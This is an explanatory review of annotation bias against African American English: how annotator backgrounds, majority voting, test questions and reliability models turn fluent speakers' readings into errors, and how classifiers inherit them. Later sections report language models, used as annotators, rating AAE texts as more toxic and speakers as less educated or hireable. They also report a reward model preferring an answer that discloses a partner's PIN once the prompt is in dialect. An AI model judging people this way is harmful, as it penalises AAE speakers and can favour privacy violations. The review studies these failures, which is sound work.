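The comparison between experts and students doesn't prove that the experts were right about aggression. Nobody asked the tweets' writers what they meant, and the two experts disagreed with each other about aggression in 13.4% of the tweets. They also admitted choosing some wrong labels by accident.

The groups may also have applied different standards. The researchers taught the students to consider alternative interpretations but deliberately let the experts define aggression for themselves. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have labelled more tweets as aggressive because missing a real threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have wanted to avoid reinforcing stereotypes about Black teenagers.

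The experts' explanations of hand gestures and prison cards show that they noticed things the students had missed, but their advantage depended on the label. For loss, the students' combined labels correlated with the experts' at 0.84, higher than the correlation between the two experts (0.66). With training, outsiders seem able to recognise most expressions of grief. When the groups disagreed about substance use in tweets that showed a joint, the students had nearly always been the ones to apply the label, so outsiders didn't under-label everything.

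Race probably doesn't explain the gap in aggression labels. One of the two students was African American, and each student labelled fewer than half as many tweets aggressive as either expert did. That is only one person, but it is consistent with the court reporter finding that belonging to the same racial group as a speaker doesn't guarantee understanding them.

### How much demographics explain in general

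The largest studies of annotators' backgrounds test whether age, gender, race or education predicts how people label many kinds of text, without focusing on AAE.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 annotations from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. Participants rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails, rewrote emails to be more polite, and answered questions about short passages. Their backgrounds somewhat affected both the ratings and the answers. Participants with a graduate degree rated emails as less polite than those who had only finished high school. They also did slightly better on the reading questions, which had right answers.

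Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white participants did, on a five-point scale. Men and women did not differ significantly. Participants aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. These estimates are fairly uncertain, because only 262 people rated offensiveness and perhaps 35 of them were Black.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores, which came from an earlier dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for white participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens infer that white annotators probably produced most of the original scores, but group size alone could explain the difference. A comment had 8.7 new ratings on average, of which roughly six would have come from white participants and one from a Black participant. An average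 of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Given the participants' low overall agreement (an alpha of 0.29), the expected correlation for a single rating would be about 0.42 even if the groups had identical views.

Demographics may also predict an individual's labels poorly even when group averages differ. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. They trained a model to predict each annotator's labels from that person's other labels. Adding the annotator's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the predictions. For men, the model scored 68.0 out of 100 without gender information, 67.7 with it, and 67.6 with annotators assigned to groups at random.

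This study did not include race, and it tested whether demographics add anything once a model has seen a person's earlier labels, which recruiters usually don't have. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the recruiter's situation by predicting the labels of people who were not in the training data. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 US annotators rated intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations and sentiment. Adding a new annotator's age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions made from the text alone.

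Demographics seemed to help the model with annotators who were already in its training data. But the improvement came mainly from people with a unique combination of features, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The model was using that combination to identify the individual. There was no consistent improvement for annotators who shared a profile with others.

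Two of the five datasets were the offensiveness and politeness ratings that Pei and Jurgens had collected. These ratings contain statistically significant differences between groups, but the differences barely help a model predict the labels of an annotator it hasn't seen. This is possible because a difference of 0.29 points between group averages is small compared with the differences between members of the same group. Xu and Jurgens also cite research in which people contradicted their own answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. No fixed feature of a person could predict those changes, because it would be the same each time the person answered.

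Orlikowski and colleagues cite conflicting work by Fleisig and others, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings but the annotators' identities made them worse. They don't know why the results differ, but suggest the choice of dataset or model may be responsible.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's judgement from a group average. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that even if white annotators are on average more likely to label AAE as toxic, that doesn't make it true of every white annotator. A recruiter who rejected a white applicant because of the average might lose someone who grew up speaking AAE.

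The fallacy concerns individuals, so group averages can still help in choosing a large pool of annotators. If one group's error rate is 20% and another's is 30%, then 100 annotators drawn at random from the first group will almost certainly make fewer errors than 100 from the second, even if many members of the second group are more accurate than many members of the first. With only three annotators from each group, individual differences could easily outweigh the difference between the groups.

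### Whether to recruit by demographic group

The best argument for demographic recruitment is that it is practical. Platforms can easily select annotators by race, and because AAE speakers are more common among Black annotators than among others, recruiting Black annotators brings in more AAE speakers even if not all of them understand the dialect. Selecting by attitude would be harder, because applicants can guess which answers to a questionnaire about racism will get them the job.

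Demographics may also matter more when a text is about the annotator's own group. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black workers rated anti-Black posts as somewhat more offensive than white workers did, by 0.30 standard deviations, but the second study found no significant difference. The general prediction studies mostly used texts that weren't about any particular group, so they could have missed such effects. If a dataset is meant to record what different people find offensive, a balanced pool of annotators is worth having even if demographics don't predict errors. Pei and Jurgens regard such differences as valid views rather than mistakes.

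But balancing a pool doesn't ensure that its annotators understand a dialect. In a pool that matches the US population, only about one annotator in eight is Black, so most AAE posts would still go mainly to outsiders. Black participants also rated ordinary Reddit comments as more offensive than white participants did, so hiring more Black annotators without checking whether they speak AAE could raise the number of "offensive" labels.

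Recruiting annotators by race has made little difference to toxicity ratings and transcripts of AAE, which is the strongest argument against it. None of the studies measured fluency, so it could still matter. The results are a reason to test applicants for fluency directly, for instance by asking what "she been married" means, instead of inferring it from their race. For posts like the one about "Jay", a project would also need somebody from the neighbourhood.

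## How majority votes and quality checks turn minority readings into errors

Even when a project recruits a fluent speaker of the dialect for every post, annotators who don't know the dialect can still determine the final label, because most datasets keep only the majority label. Common quality checks can also remove the fluent speaker's labels or give them very little weight.

### How a correct label loses the vote

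Suppose annotators who aren't fluent in a dialect wrongly label harmless posts in it as offensive 40% of the time, while fluent speakers do so 10% of the time. Three annotators label each post independently, and the majority decides the final label.

With one insider who is wrong 10% of the time and two outsiders who are each wrong 40% of the time, the majority label is wrong about 21% of the time. Both outsiders are wrong in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), and then the insider's label makes no difference. In another 4.8% of cases (0.48 × 0.1), exactly one outsider is wrong and the insider makes the same mistake.

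| Insiders among the three annotators | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| One | 21% |
| Two | 8% |
| Three | 3% |

Adding one insider clearly helps, but the insider alone would have been wrong only 10% of the time, and the two outsiders doubled that error rate. In about seven out of ten wrong labels, the insider had given the right answer and was outvoted.

Random assignment rarely puts two annotators fluent in the dialect on the same post. If one annotator in eight is fluent, only about 4% of posts will get two or more fluent annotators, and the majority will be wrong about 30% of the time overall, which is not much better than having no fluent annotators.

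Adding annotators who don't know the dialect slowly makes the majority vote more accurate, as long as each is right more often than not. If each misreads a post 40% of the time, the majority vote is wrong 32% of the time with five annotators and 25% with eleven. But if each misreads a certain kind of post 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time with three annotators, 68% with five and 75% with eleven.

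### When outsiders share a misunderstanding

These figures assume that outsiders make mistakes independently of each other. With dialects this is often false, because people who don't know an expression tend to misread the same posts.

In the extreme case, 40% of the harmless posts contain an expression that every outsider misreads, and outsiders make no mistakes on the rest. Each outsider is still wrong 40% of the time, but a majority vote among outsiders is now wrong just as often, however many of them vote. A single insider no longer helps, because the two outsiders always vote together. With two insiders and one outsider, the error rate is still 8%.

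In a milder, more realistic case, half of the harmless posts contain an expression that 70% of outsiders misread, and outsiders mislabel 10% of the other half. Their average error rate is still 40%, but a majority vote of three outsiders is wrong 41% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 42% of the time. The error rate for a very large group would approach 50%, because the majority would mislabel nearly every post with the misleading expression and almost none of the others. Adding outsiders can therefore increase errors even if they are right more often than not on average.

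### High agreement with many errors

Dataset creators often judge quality by how much annotators agree, even though annotators who share a misreading also agree. Two independent annotators who are each right about a yes-or-no question 90% of the time will agree on 82% of posts, and so will two who are each wrong 90% of the time. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, so their agreement overstated their accuracy.

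An average agreement rate can also hide a problem that affects only one dialect. If 50 of 1,000 posts are in a dialect and outsiders make independent errors on 40% of them, two outsiders will agree on only 52% of those posts. If they agree on 95% of the rest, overall agreement is still about 93%.

### Test questions with the wrong answers

Crowdsourcing projects often include test questions to catch careless workers. Appen's *Quality Management*, a guide for clients of the crowdsourcing platform, says that the client writes both the questions and the answers. Workers must first pass a quiz, and after that each page of work contains one hidden test question. If a worker's accuracy falls below the minimum, Appen removes them, discards their labels and has someone else do the work.

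If the client misreads the dialect, a fluent worker loses marks for correct answers. Suppose a test has 20 questions, and workers must match the official answer on at least 16 to stay. Four of the questions use dialect posts, and their official answers are wrong. A fluent worker who labels 95% of posts correctly would fail about half the time. A worker unfamiliar with the dialect, who shares the client's misunderstandings and matches the official answers 95% of the time, would fail about once in 400 attempts.

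Insiders who stay may also change how they label. Appen intends the test questions to train workers as well as select them, so an insider who wants to keep the job has a reason to match the client's answers even when they are wrong.

*Zamel* is a slur in Morocco and a type of singing in Yemen. A Yemeni annotator who labelled a post about the singing harmless would fail a test question written by a Moroccan who knew only the slur. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic Facebook posts, excluded annotators from Arab countries who scored below 80% on 50 control posts written by the researchers. The remaining 106 averaged 94%, which shows that they could apply the researchers' standard. It can't show whether that standard was right for every dialect, because anyone who often disagreed with it had already been excluded.

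### Excluding annotators who disagree

Some projects instead remove annotators whose labels differ too much from everyone else's. In this small example, two outsiders and one insider label the same 20 posts as offensive or harmless:

| Posts | Number | Outsider A | Outsider B | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy posts | 10 | Right | Right | Right |
| Harmless dialect posts | 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
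| Posts where A slips | 2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Posts where B slips | 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |

The annotator who knows the dialect labels all 20 posts correctly, while those who don't know it each label only 12 correctly. But the annotators who don't know the dialect agree with each other on 16 posts, and the one who does agrees with each of them on only 12. A rule that removes the annotator with the lowest agreement would therefore remove the only one who made no mistakes.

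Some projects exclude annotators for low agreement with the others. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments about immigrants, rejected a candidate who had passed the attention checks but whose average kappa with the others was only 0.13 on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. A low kappa doesn't show whether this person was careless or understood the comments differently.

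Dataset creators also face pressure to report high agreement among annotators. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), creators worried that reviewers would take low agreement as a sign of poor data.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of finding bad annotators from their labels alone, on two datasets that included spammers, meaning people the original researchers had rejected for poor-quality work. One dataset had 123 people rating the safety of chatbot conversations, and the other was a survey of 207 crowd workers. The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of people, and on the survey they never classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did. When they removed more than about 5%, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators.

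Methods for detecting spammers assume that they answer randomly, but most of the real spammers labelled much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most common answer without reading anything may agree with the majority more often than an insider who reads every post carefully. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other evidence, such as time spent on the task and test questions with unambiguous answers.

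### Models that infer reliability from agreement

A more sophisticated approach keeps every label but gives more weight to reliable annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They developed their model for medical records, but many later methods of combining crowd workers' labels build on it.

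A model that accounts for each annotator's reliability can choose the correct label even when most annotators chose another. In a worked example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose one category and a third chooses another. The model gives the third annotator's choice a probability of 89% because that category is more common and the third annotator is more reliable. The example assumes the reliabilities are known, but in practice the model has to infer them from the labels.

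Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe a simple version in which each annotator has a single accuracy. Applied to the 20 posts above, it works like this:

1. Start with the majority labels. The six dialect posts are "offensive".
2. Score the annotators against these labels. Each outsider matches 18 of 20 (90%) and the insider 14 (70%).
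3. Use the scores to recalculate each label. For a dialect post, "offensive" gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 and "harmless" gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007, so the probability of "offensive" is 97%.
4. Score the annotators again using the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

The model estimates that each outsider is 89% accurate and the insider 63%, when the true figures are 60% and 100%. As a result, it gives an outsider's label about four times as much weight as the insider's. If one of these outsiders disagreed about another post with two insiders who were also rated at 63%, the model would favour the outsider's label, although a simple majority vote would have favoured the insiders'.

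A better starting point wouldn't solve this. If errors are assumed to be independent, these accuracies fit the 20 posts perfectly, and the only equally good fit has every annotator usually wrong. The model can't detect that the outsiders agree because they share a misunderstanding. *Max-MIG* (2019) likewise says that methods requiring independent mistakes give biased results when mistakes are highly correlated.

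Dawid and Skene's full model estimates separate error rates for each true label, so it can allow for an annotator who calls too many things offensive. But it doesn't estimate separate rates for each dialect.

Gao and Zhou show when these models outperform majority voting. If a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses at random, the model can identify the experts because they agree with one another and the guessers don't. But outsiders who share a misunderstanding also agree with one another, so they look like experts.

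The model can fail even when annotators share no misunderstandings. In another of Gao and Zhou's examples, half of the annotators are right 80% of the time about a common type of item and guess about a rare type, while the other half know only the rare type. The model gives most of the weight to the annotators who know the common type. In a large dataset, there is at least a 30% chance that it makes at least one error for every eight rare items. A majority vote does much better when there are many annotators, because the guesses tend to cancel out. The model could mislabel text in a dialect that makes up a small part of a dataset for the same reason that it mislabels the rare items.

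In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 20% of whom belonged to a minority that gave different answers on some items. Each item had five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related models became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. This is largely because the minority is usually outnumbered. With five annotators drawn at random, it would have a majority on only about 6% of items and no annotators on a third of them. The simulation treats both groups' answers as valid, but the minority would be outvoted just as often if only its answers were right.

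### Whose labels lose in real datasets

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators by calculating each annotator's agreement (kappa) with the majority label for hate speech, sentiment and each of six emotions. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority.

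Only the sentiment dataset included annotators' backgrounds. White annotators' agreement with the majority had an average kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or politics. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, so a randomly chosen white annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time. The gap may also be less certain than it looks, because the reported test implies about 2,390 scores, far more than the number of annotators. Low agreement alone can't show whether an annotator was careless, held a different opinion or understood something that the others missed.

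Newer studies confirm that majority votes override many annotators, but provide less information about who those annotators are. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed test posts, 405 were labelled only as hate speech or offensive, so at least one worker labelled each of the other 545 as normal.

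Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the disputes between "hateful" and "offensive" come mostly from different standards, because annotators who chose different labels often highlighted the same words as their reason. The shared highlights are good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against misunderstanding, because two annotators could both highlight a reclaimed slur even if only one of them recognised it as friendly. HateXplain has no information about annotators' backgrounds, so nobody can tell from it whether insiders were outvoted more often.

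*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rules that different groups seem to follow when judging whether content is safe. Most groups had rules that identified content as unsafe where the majority had labelled it safe. The rules of white people, women, college graduates and Gen Z, each the majority in its category, were closer to those of the overall vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective, but the result for women suggests that the favoured perspective depends on who is most numerous in the pool. The rules in the safety study can only make content seem less safe, so they can't reveal the error that matters for harmless dialect posts, where a group recognises that a post is harmless and the majority doesn't.

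None of these studies measured how often fluent speakers of a dialect lose a vote or fail a quality check, and few datasets include enough information about annotators to measure it. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in research papers from 2018 to 2025, and found that only 24% included any information about annotators' language proficiency. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, don't report annotators' demographics.

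### The case for releasing every label

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish each annotator's labels, preferably under anonymous identifiers, along with background information where they can share it responsibly. They also want creators to document how they recruited annotators and assigned texts to them.

In the example with 20 posts, the majority labels alone show no sign of a problem. Vote counts show that ten posts had a two-to-one split, but not who disagreed. Individual labels show that the same annotator dissented on six of the ten, and anyone who read those six would notice that they were all in dialect. If the dataset also recorded that this annotator was fluent in the dialect, a researcher would have good reason to check the majority's labels. Keeping individual labels would also allow researchers to train models on them later.

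The two Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues studied don't include each annotator's labels. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, the Founta data was released with only the final labels, and the Davidson data with vote counts. Researchers therefore can't use the published labels to find out whether AAE speakers were among the outvoted annotators.

The main objection to publishing detailed annotator profiles is that they could identify someone in a small pool, especially the only speaker of a dialect. Annotators may not want their judgements of hate speech traced back to them. A dataset's creator could reduce this risk by publishing anonymous labels and recording only whether each annotator is fluent in the dialect, which would be enough to check whether fluent speakers are repeatedly outvoted.

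## What models learn from labels that are worse for one group

A classifier learns to predict its training labels, whether or not they are right. If two outsiders outvoted an insider on a harmless AAE post, training treats the outsiders' misreading as the correct answer. The amount of harm depends on whether the errors are spread evenly over a group's texts or concentrated on certain expressions, and on how developers use the predictions.

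### How labelling errors move the cut-off

Let p be the probability that a text is truly offensive, given its words. The earlier formula for the share of a group's texts labelled positive also works for a single text, and it can be rearranged as

P(labelled offensive) = (1 − a_g − b_g)p + a_g

With enough data, a flexible classifier learns this quantity instead of p. It can do this without being given the writer's group, because the words usually reveal the dialect.

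Suppose the classifier flags a text when its predicted probability exceeds a cut-off t. Solving for p gives the true probability at which it starts to flag texts from each group:

p = (t − a_g) / (1 − a_g − b_g)

The table applies this to the two groups from the earlier example, whose posts were equally offensive but whose labels were not equally accurate:

| Cut-off on the predicted probability | First group (a = 5%, b = 10%) | Second group (a = 20%, b = 10%) |
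|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags posts from the second group on weaker evidence, but this affects only posts whose true probability of being harmful is between 0.43 and 0.53. A plainly harmless post with a true probability of 0.02 gets a prediction of 0.07 in the first group and 0.21 in the second, so it isn't flagged in either. Annotators wrongly flagged 20% of the second group's harmless posts, but the classifier may wrongly flag far fewer because it averages the labels of many similar posts.

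A platform that wants to miss less abuse might lower its cut-off to 0.2, but it would then flag every post the second group writes. If a platform used the predictions to decide which posts moderators check first, they would check the second group's harmless posts before the first group's, because the second group's score three times as high.

(If a and b are equal, the formula gives 0.5 for a cut-off of 0.5, as long as both are below one half. Large errors that fall evenly on offensive and harmless texts don't move this cut-off at all.)

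### Errors that a classifier amplifies

In practice, annotators misread particular expressions, but the formula treats every harmless post in a group as equally likely to be misread. In the earlier example, half of a group's harmless posts contain a misleading expression, and a majority vote of three outsiders mislabels 78% of those posts and 3% of the rest.

A classifier trained on these labels will learn that a harmless post with the expression has about a 78% chance of being labelled offensive. With a cut-off of 0.5, it will flag all such posts and almost none of the others. Its false positive rate will be about 50%, compared with 41% in the training labels. This is close to the result of having a very large group of outsiders vote on every post.

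This could partly explain the high false positive rates on AAE that Sap and colleagues found, although the many "offensive" labels on AAE tweets in the training data would have had a similar effect.

### Why the test hides the errors

Developers usually test a classifier on texts that the same annotators labelled in the same way. Suppose one classifier has learned to reproduce the second group's labels exactly, including the 180 harmless posts with an "offensive" label and the 10 offensive posts that annotators missed. Another classifier is always right. This is how they would compare on the second group's 1,000 posts:

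| | Copies the labels | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the test labels | 100% | 81% |
| True accuracy | 81% | 100% |
| "Offensive" posts missed, according to the test labels | 0% | 67% |
| True false positive rate | 20% | 0% |

Anyone who relied on the test would choose the biased classifier. They would also conclude that the correct one performs worse for this group than for the first, where it would score 94.5% because the labels contain fewer errors. A larger test set wouldn't help if the additional labels had the same errors.

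### When a fairness constraint backfires

A developer who finds that a classifier flags a smaller share of one group's offensive posts can impose a fairness constraint, a rule that makes training equalise some rate between groups. A common choice is the true positive rate, the share of truly offensive posts that the classifier flags. But the developer must calculate this rate from the available labels.

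The classifier that is always right catches every offensive post in both groups, but according to the labels it catches only 90 of the first group's 135 "offensive" posts (67%) and 90 of the second group's 270 (33%). One way to equalise these apparent rates at 67% would be to flag another 90 of the second group's posts with "offensive" labels, all of them harmless. The constraint, which is meant to make the classifier fairer to this group, would then have raised the group's true false positive rate from 0% to 10%.

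Wang and colleagues give an example in which the constraint harms the group whose labels are correct. Group A has 400 cases with correct labels. Group B has 600, and a quarter of its labels are wrong. Each case has two yes-or-no features, and one classifier has to make the same prediction for all cases with the same features, whichever group they belong to. The table compares the most accurate classifier of this kind, judged by the labels, with the one that Wang and colleagues obtain when they require equal true positive rates:

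| | No constraint | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate from the labels, group A | 100% | 50% |
| True positive rate from the labels, group B | 50% | 50% |
| Actual true positive rate, group A | 100% | 50% |
| Actual true positive rate, group B | 67% | 67% |
| Actual accuracy, group A | 100% | 50% |
| Actual accuracy, group B | 83% | 83% |

The constrained classifier appears perfectly fair when measured against the labels, but it catches a smaller share of group A's actual positive cases than of group B's. Group A's accuracy has halved, with no gain for group B.

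Wang and colleagues also tried this on Adult, a standard dataset of census records, after randomly reversing 30% of the women's labels. When they required equal true positive rates for women and men, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels they had not changed. Because they created the errors and the data contains no language, the result shows that the harm can occur but not how large it would be for dialects.

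Their general formula for the hidden unfairness is less convincing. It assumes that the classifier's predictions depend on the true label only through the recorded one, which isn't always true. For group B in the example above, the formula gives a true positive rate of 42%, but the actual rate is 67%.

Fairness constraints can still help in some cases. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which constraints improved accuracy when every group's labels were equally noisy. But a developer needs some idea of each group's label error rates to know whether a constraint will help.

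A single fairness measure can mislead even if the test labels are correct. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when false positives are the only measure. This can happen because a system that recognises very little in a language may seldom flag anything in it, whether harmless or hateful.

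### Classifiers with nothing but labels to learn from

In a 2019 study of five Twitter datasets, Davidson and colleagues chose simple classifiers. Each classifier learned from the labelled tweets how much weight to give words and phrases of up to three words. The researchers avoided word representations learned from other text because these could have added their own biases.

They then applied the classifiers to random samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who wrote mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by users who wrote mostly in White-aligned English:

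| Training data | Who labelled it | Predicted label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy (2016) | The researchers | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| | | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem (2016) | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson and others (2017) | US crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck and others (2017) | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
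| Founta and others (2018) | Crowd workers | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The gap was smallest for Golbeck's harassment label and largest for the two labels in the 2017 data. It reversed only for the racism label in the oldest dataset. Most of that dataset's racist examples were anti-Muslim, and the classifier trained on it rarely predicted racism at all.

These figures don't show how many of the flagged tweets were harmless, but Founta and others estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets on Twitter are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. The classifier trained on their data labelled 8.0% of White-aligned tweets and 17.8% of AAE tweets as abusive, so it probably flagged too many tweets in both dialects. Even if 6% of the AAE tweets were abusive, which is twice the top of the estimated range, about two thirds of the AAE tweets it flagged would be false positives.

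These classifiers learned their associations with AAE only from the labelled tweets, which shows that a large dialect gap can appear in a model trained on no other text. The gap doesn't prove the labels were wrong, because keyword searches had collected an unusual selection of AAE tweets, which could also explain it.

### Language models as annotators

Developers and researchers now increasingly have language models label their texts. This removes the human annotators but not necessarily their errors.

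In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had language models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers assigned AAE tweets to categories such as "hate" and "offensive" more often than tweets in standard English, and had a higher false positive rate for AAE. So the dialect gap that Davidson and colleagues found with human labels also appears with labels from language models.

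Okpala and Cheng also added information about dialect to the models' instructions, which increased the share of AAE tweets that the models assigned to the negative categories. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, a notice about dialect had made human annotators more lenient. The explanation in that notice may have mattered more than the name of the dialect. Mentioning the dialect to a language model might even strengthen a stereotype.

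Newer models show a similar tendency. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation and 15 personal introductions in standard English, then made AAE versions by adding features such as habitual "be" and "ain't". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text without being told its dialect:

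| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for AAE (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |

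Matched pairs have a great advantage over ordinary test sets, because they can reveal errors without a reference label. If two messages mean the same thing and a model calls only one of them toxic, at least one of the two labels must be wrong. The pairs can't show which one, however. Since all the messages expressed frustration or confrontation, some of the models' errors may have been failures to recognise anger in standard English. (Dorn and colleagues, who had labels from fluent speakers, did find more false positives for anger in AAE.)

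The largest gaps are also the hardest to call errors. When a model labels an AAE introduction as lacking a "professional tone", the label may reflect a convention of American workplaces, although Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis. Llama 4 Maverick's labels for whether a writer had been in prison are harder to defend, because it answered yes 22% of the time for the AAE introductions and never for the standard English versions.

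All 19 models judged the same 35 pairs, so their results are not independent. If a few of the AAE versions were unnatural or harsher than the originals, they could have affected every model's judgments. For anger, the difference was statistically significant in only nine models.

Changing a person's name had much smaller effects than changing the dialect. In a separate experiment with short biographical texts, distinctively Black names raised the share of "yes" answers to whether the person was aggressive by 1.2 points on average, and made the person slightly more likely to be judged hireable. A developer who checked for racial bias only by swapping names could easily conclude that a model was fair, or even that it favoured Black applicants.

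*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* avoids invented AAE by translating real tweets into standard English. Six open models gave the two versions of a tweet different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Faulty translations could cause such differences, so the researchers also looked only at tweets that kept the same label after translation into standard English and back, and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. For Google's Gemma 3, this restriction raised the share of matching labels only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so translation errors seem to explain little of that model's inconsistency. The mismatches don't show whether the AAE versions received more negative labels.

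A majority vote among several models is unlikely to help if nearly all of them err in the same direction. Another idea is to tell a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini on 1,200 machine-generated statements about minorities. The models matched human labels better when told to answer as a member of the group being discussed than as an outsider.

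But those statements were about minority groups, not written in their dialects. The in-group personas were generally better at catching hate and worse at recognising harmless statements, which is the wrong trade-off if the aim is to protect friendly banter in AAE. Personas are also no substitute for human annotators. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* found that the biases of models with assigned personas differed significantly from those of human annotators.

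### Preferences between answers

Human labels also influence how chatbots write. In a common training method, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If annotators dislike an unfamiliar dialect, or few of the answers they compare are written in it, the reward model may score answers in that dialect inaccurately.

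In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then converted the prompts and answers into AAE with software that changes grammar and spelling by fixed rules. Every model chose the preferred answer less often after the conversion, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

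In one case, the user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. When the question and answers were converted into the dialect ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), the model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores models gave the same answer in both dialects. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. Results were mixed on their other dataset, 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, which weakens the evidence of prejudice. Six models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE and two had no clear preference.

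The conversion may explain much of this contrast. AAE-speaking linguistics students had earlier rated texts from the spelling software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so a reward model could be penalising odd text more than AAE. The texts written by people were mostly tweets, and the researchers had to score them without the prompt that a reward model normally receives. Neither dataset is a fair test of natural AAE in a conversation with a chatbot.

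The models also scored standard English replies to AAE prompts higher than AAE replies. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Giving away a PIN is an error in any dialect, but whether a reply should match the user's dialect is a matter of preference.

It is also unclear whether annotators caused any of these results. Developers publish little about who annotates their preference data, and some of the test's "preferred" answers came from stronger language models. Mire and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy is partly due to a lack of AAE in the training data. A reward model can do badly on a dialect that is rare in its training data even if every label is correct.

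### Prejudice learned from unlabelled text

During pretraining, before anyone trains a language model on labels or preferences, the model learns to predict words in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that models acquire prejudice against AAE speakers at this stage.

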